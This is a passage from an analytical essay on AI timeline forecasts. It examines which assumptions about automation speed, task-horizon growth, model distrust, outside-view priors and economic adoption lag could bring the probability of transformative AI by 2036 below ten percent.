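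A forecaster who considers those extremes typical can get below ten percent for 99% automation by 2036. With β at 1 and automation as slow as Kwa allows, the earlier hand calculation put 99% automation in 2042. The date moves up only to about 2039 if AI could already do half of AI research in January 2026, the top of Kwa's range. But on the 2039 path, AI does about 90% of the research by early 2031 and 98% by the end of 2036, so the low probability depends on setting the milestone at 99%.

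The evidence from Anthropic counts against weak feedback. Cotra notes that in its stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and she judges from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. Weak feedback is still possible, because some of METR's analyses show little acceleration and Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up.

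Coding uplift provides a separate test of the AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues cite surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. Uplift minus one therefore doubled about every two months, or every three and a half months after a correction for one unusually strong model. If the true uplift in August was only 1.04x, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, and the Automated Coder needs 20x, the median doubling time would have to be about 28 months, eight times the corrected figure, to bring the 2036 probability down to ten percent. This assumes that the doubling time is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Staff probably overestimate their uplift, but a constant bias would not explain such rapid growth.

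### Slow horizon growth and a distant target

Task-horizon forecasts give low probabilities when horizons grow slowly or the target horizon is very long. The table shows the median doubling time at which the 2036 probability is ten percent, starting from a 40-hour horizon. As before, the 80% range for the doubling time is half to twice the median.

| Target horizon | Median doubling time, no slowdown | Median doubling time if growth halves after 2030 |
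|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 43 months | 30 months |
| 100 work-years | 20 months | 14 months |
| 10,000 work-years | 13 months | 9 months |

METR measured a task-horizon doubling time of seven months for 2019–2025, and the recent doubling time is about four months, so every entry in the table requires a marked break from the trend. That break would also have to come soon, because four more years at the recent pace would make horizons much longer.

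A combination of less extreme assumptions comes closer. If the horizon on real work is 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks (as Naam calculated for OpenAI at 80% success), growth halves after 2030, and the target is 10,000 work-years, the original seven-month doubling time gives a 2036 probability of about ten percent. This is the most plausible sceptical combination for the horizon trend, because some evidence supports two of its three assumptions and METR measured the doubling time over six years.

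The target is the weakest of the three assumptions. A person's whole career is only about 40 work-years, and organisations complete larger programmes by dividing the work. AI would not have to complete projects 250 times longer than any individual can before it could do research as well as people do. With a target of 100 work-years and the other two assumptions unchanged, the median doubling time would have to be about ten months to bring the 2036 probability below ten percent. Naam's ratio may also be partly due to the curve METR fits, and using both the full gap and a distant target may count AI's difficulty with long, messy projects twice.

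### How recent forecasts have done

Most of these settings require AI to progress much more slowly than it has since 2024. Forecasters who expected slower progress have done badly over that period. Todd's scoring includes predictions he made on a forecasting panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

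The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

This record is strong evidence against sceptical forecasts of near-term progress and weaker evidence about 2036. It covers eighteen months, consists mostly of benchmarks and revenue, and doesn't measure the training requirement, which remains the largest uncertainty in the compute-centric models. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still believe that the last few percent of research tasks will take decades to automate.

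The record also doesn't favour the fastest forecasts in every area. Progress on the AI Futures Project's own measures has been 70–90% as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now.

### How much distrust it takes

A forecaster can also accept a model's settings but doubt the model itself. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of the milestone by 2036, and the forecaster thinks there is a probability w that the model is broadly right. If the milestone cannot arrive by 2036 when the model is wrong, the total probability is 50% × w, which is below ten percent only if w is below 0.2. If the milestone has a 5% chance when the model is wrong, w must be below about 0.11.

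| Probability from the model | Largest w if the alternative gives 0% | Largest w if the alternative gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The tournament suggests how little some careful people have trusted the model. If the superforecasters thought the milestone impossible whenever the Direct Approach was wrong, then given the model's 53%, their 13% for AGI by 2070 would imply a w of about 0.25, and their 3.75% for an economic transformation would imply 0.07.

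There are good reasons to put little trust in these models. They share much of their evidence and many of their assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of rows in the first table suggests. For example, Davidson took his requirement from Cotra, and Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model. Nearly all the models also treat capability as a smooth function of effective compute or time, and infer progress on all research from progress on tasks that are easy to score.

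The last assumption is the most doubtful. As Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but the gap between those tasks and open-ended work is growing. In their group's first evaluation of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier agents produced. If AI research depends on abilities that current benchmarks barely measure, all the models could overestimate the 2036 probability.

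But distrusting a model does not make its milestone impossible. A w below 0.2 leads to a total below ten percent only if the alternative to the model also gives a low probability. The obvious alternative is an outside-view model, which ignores the details of AI systems and relies on base rates. Davidson built one before the Full Takeoff Model, called semi-informative priors. It treats each period of AI research as a failed trial and estimates the chance that the next will succeed:

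chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (m + n)

n is the number of failures so far, and 1/m is the chance that the first trial would have succeeded. If every calendar year since 1956 counts as one trial, n is 70. With a first-trial chance of 1 in 300, the probability of success over the next ten years is only 2.6%. It reaches ten percent only if the first-trial chance was about 1 in 21.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If each trial is a fixed amount of research instead of a fixed period of time, and the next ten years contain as much AI research as the previous seventy, the same starting chance gives 16%. Davidson's published version includes several definitions of a trial. According to Epoch AI's review, it gives 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050, or about 7.5% by the end of 2036. Two other outside-view models in the review, based on past scientific insights and on past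 changes in economic growth, give about 5%.

Forecasters who rely almost entirely on such models can therefore stay below ten percent, but giving even modest weight to a more detailed model takes them above it. For the review, Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted them. They gave about half the weight to Cotra's comparisons with biology and nearly all the rest to outside-view models, and the weighted average still passed ten percent in 2032.

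The outside view also leaves out most of what people have learned about AI since 2020. For the same amount of research, it would give the same probability whether AI agents could complete ten-minute tasks or ten-hour ones. In the latest known failure of a detailed model, the AI Futures Project's forecast assigned less than 4% probability to the acceleration METR reported, so it underestimated the pace of progress. That error is a reason to trust the model less, but not to adopt a later date.

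### If the economy has to change too

A stricter milestone lowers the probability more easily than any change to the models. In most of the models, AI counts as transformative before anyone deploys it, but the tournament's growth threshold also requires adoption on a huge scale.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the timing of societal change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want such bottlenecks studied and reformed, and do not treat today's delays as permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had already described even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Their view is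 compatible with a high 2036 probability for automated coding and a low one for explosive economic growth, though they give no number for either.

A simple way to show the effect of a lag between automation and economic change is to take Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder and assume that an economic transformation follows a fixed number of years later.

| Lag | Automated Coder needed by | Probability of economic transformation by the end of 2036 |
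|---|---|---|
| None | End of 2036 | About 70% |
| 5 years | End of 2031 | 59% |
| 8 years | End of 2028 | 37% |
| 9 years | End of 2027 | 20% |
| 10 years | End of 2026 | 2% |

With a lag of ten years, the 2036 probability is below ten percent, even though Lifland expects automated coding soon. The November forecasts, which put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, would not change this much, because adding ten years gives 2037, one year too late.

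However, the forecaster would have to be very sure of the lag to get below 10%. Someone who gives an 80% chance to a ten-year lag and a 20% chance to a five-year lag gets about 13%. The lag could also shrink if AI helps to redesign workplaces, run trials or build robots, and competition would push companies to adopt systems that can replace most office work. But counting the lag from the Automated Coder favors an earlier date, since software engineering is a small part of the economy and later milestones may take years more.

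So far the economic evidence fits a long lag better than a short one. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year, but only about a thousandth of world output. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. Adoption is also ahead of forecasts, but it is so low that annual economic growth of 15% by 2036 would require a far larger change than any the economy has yet shown.
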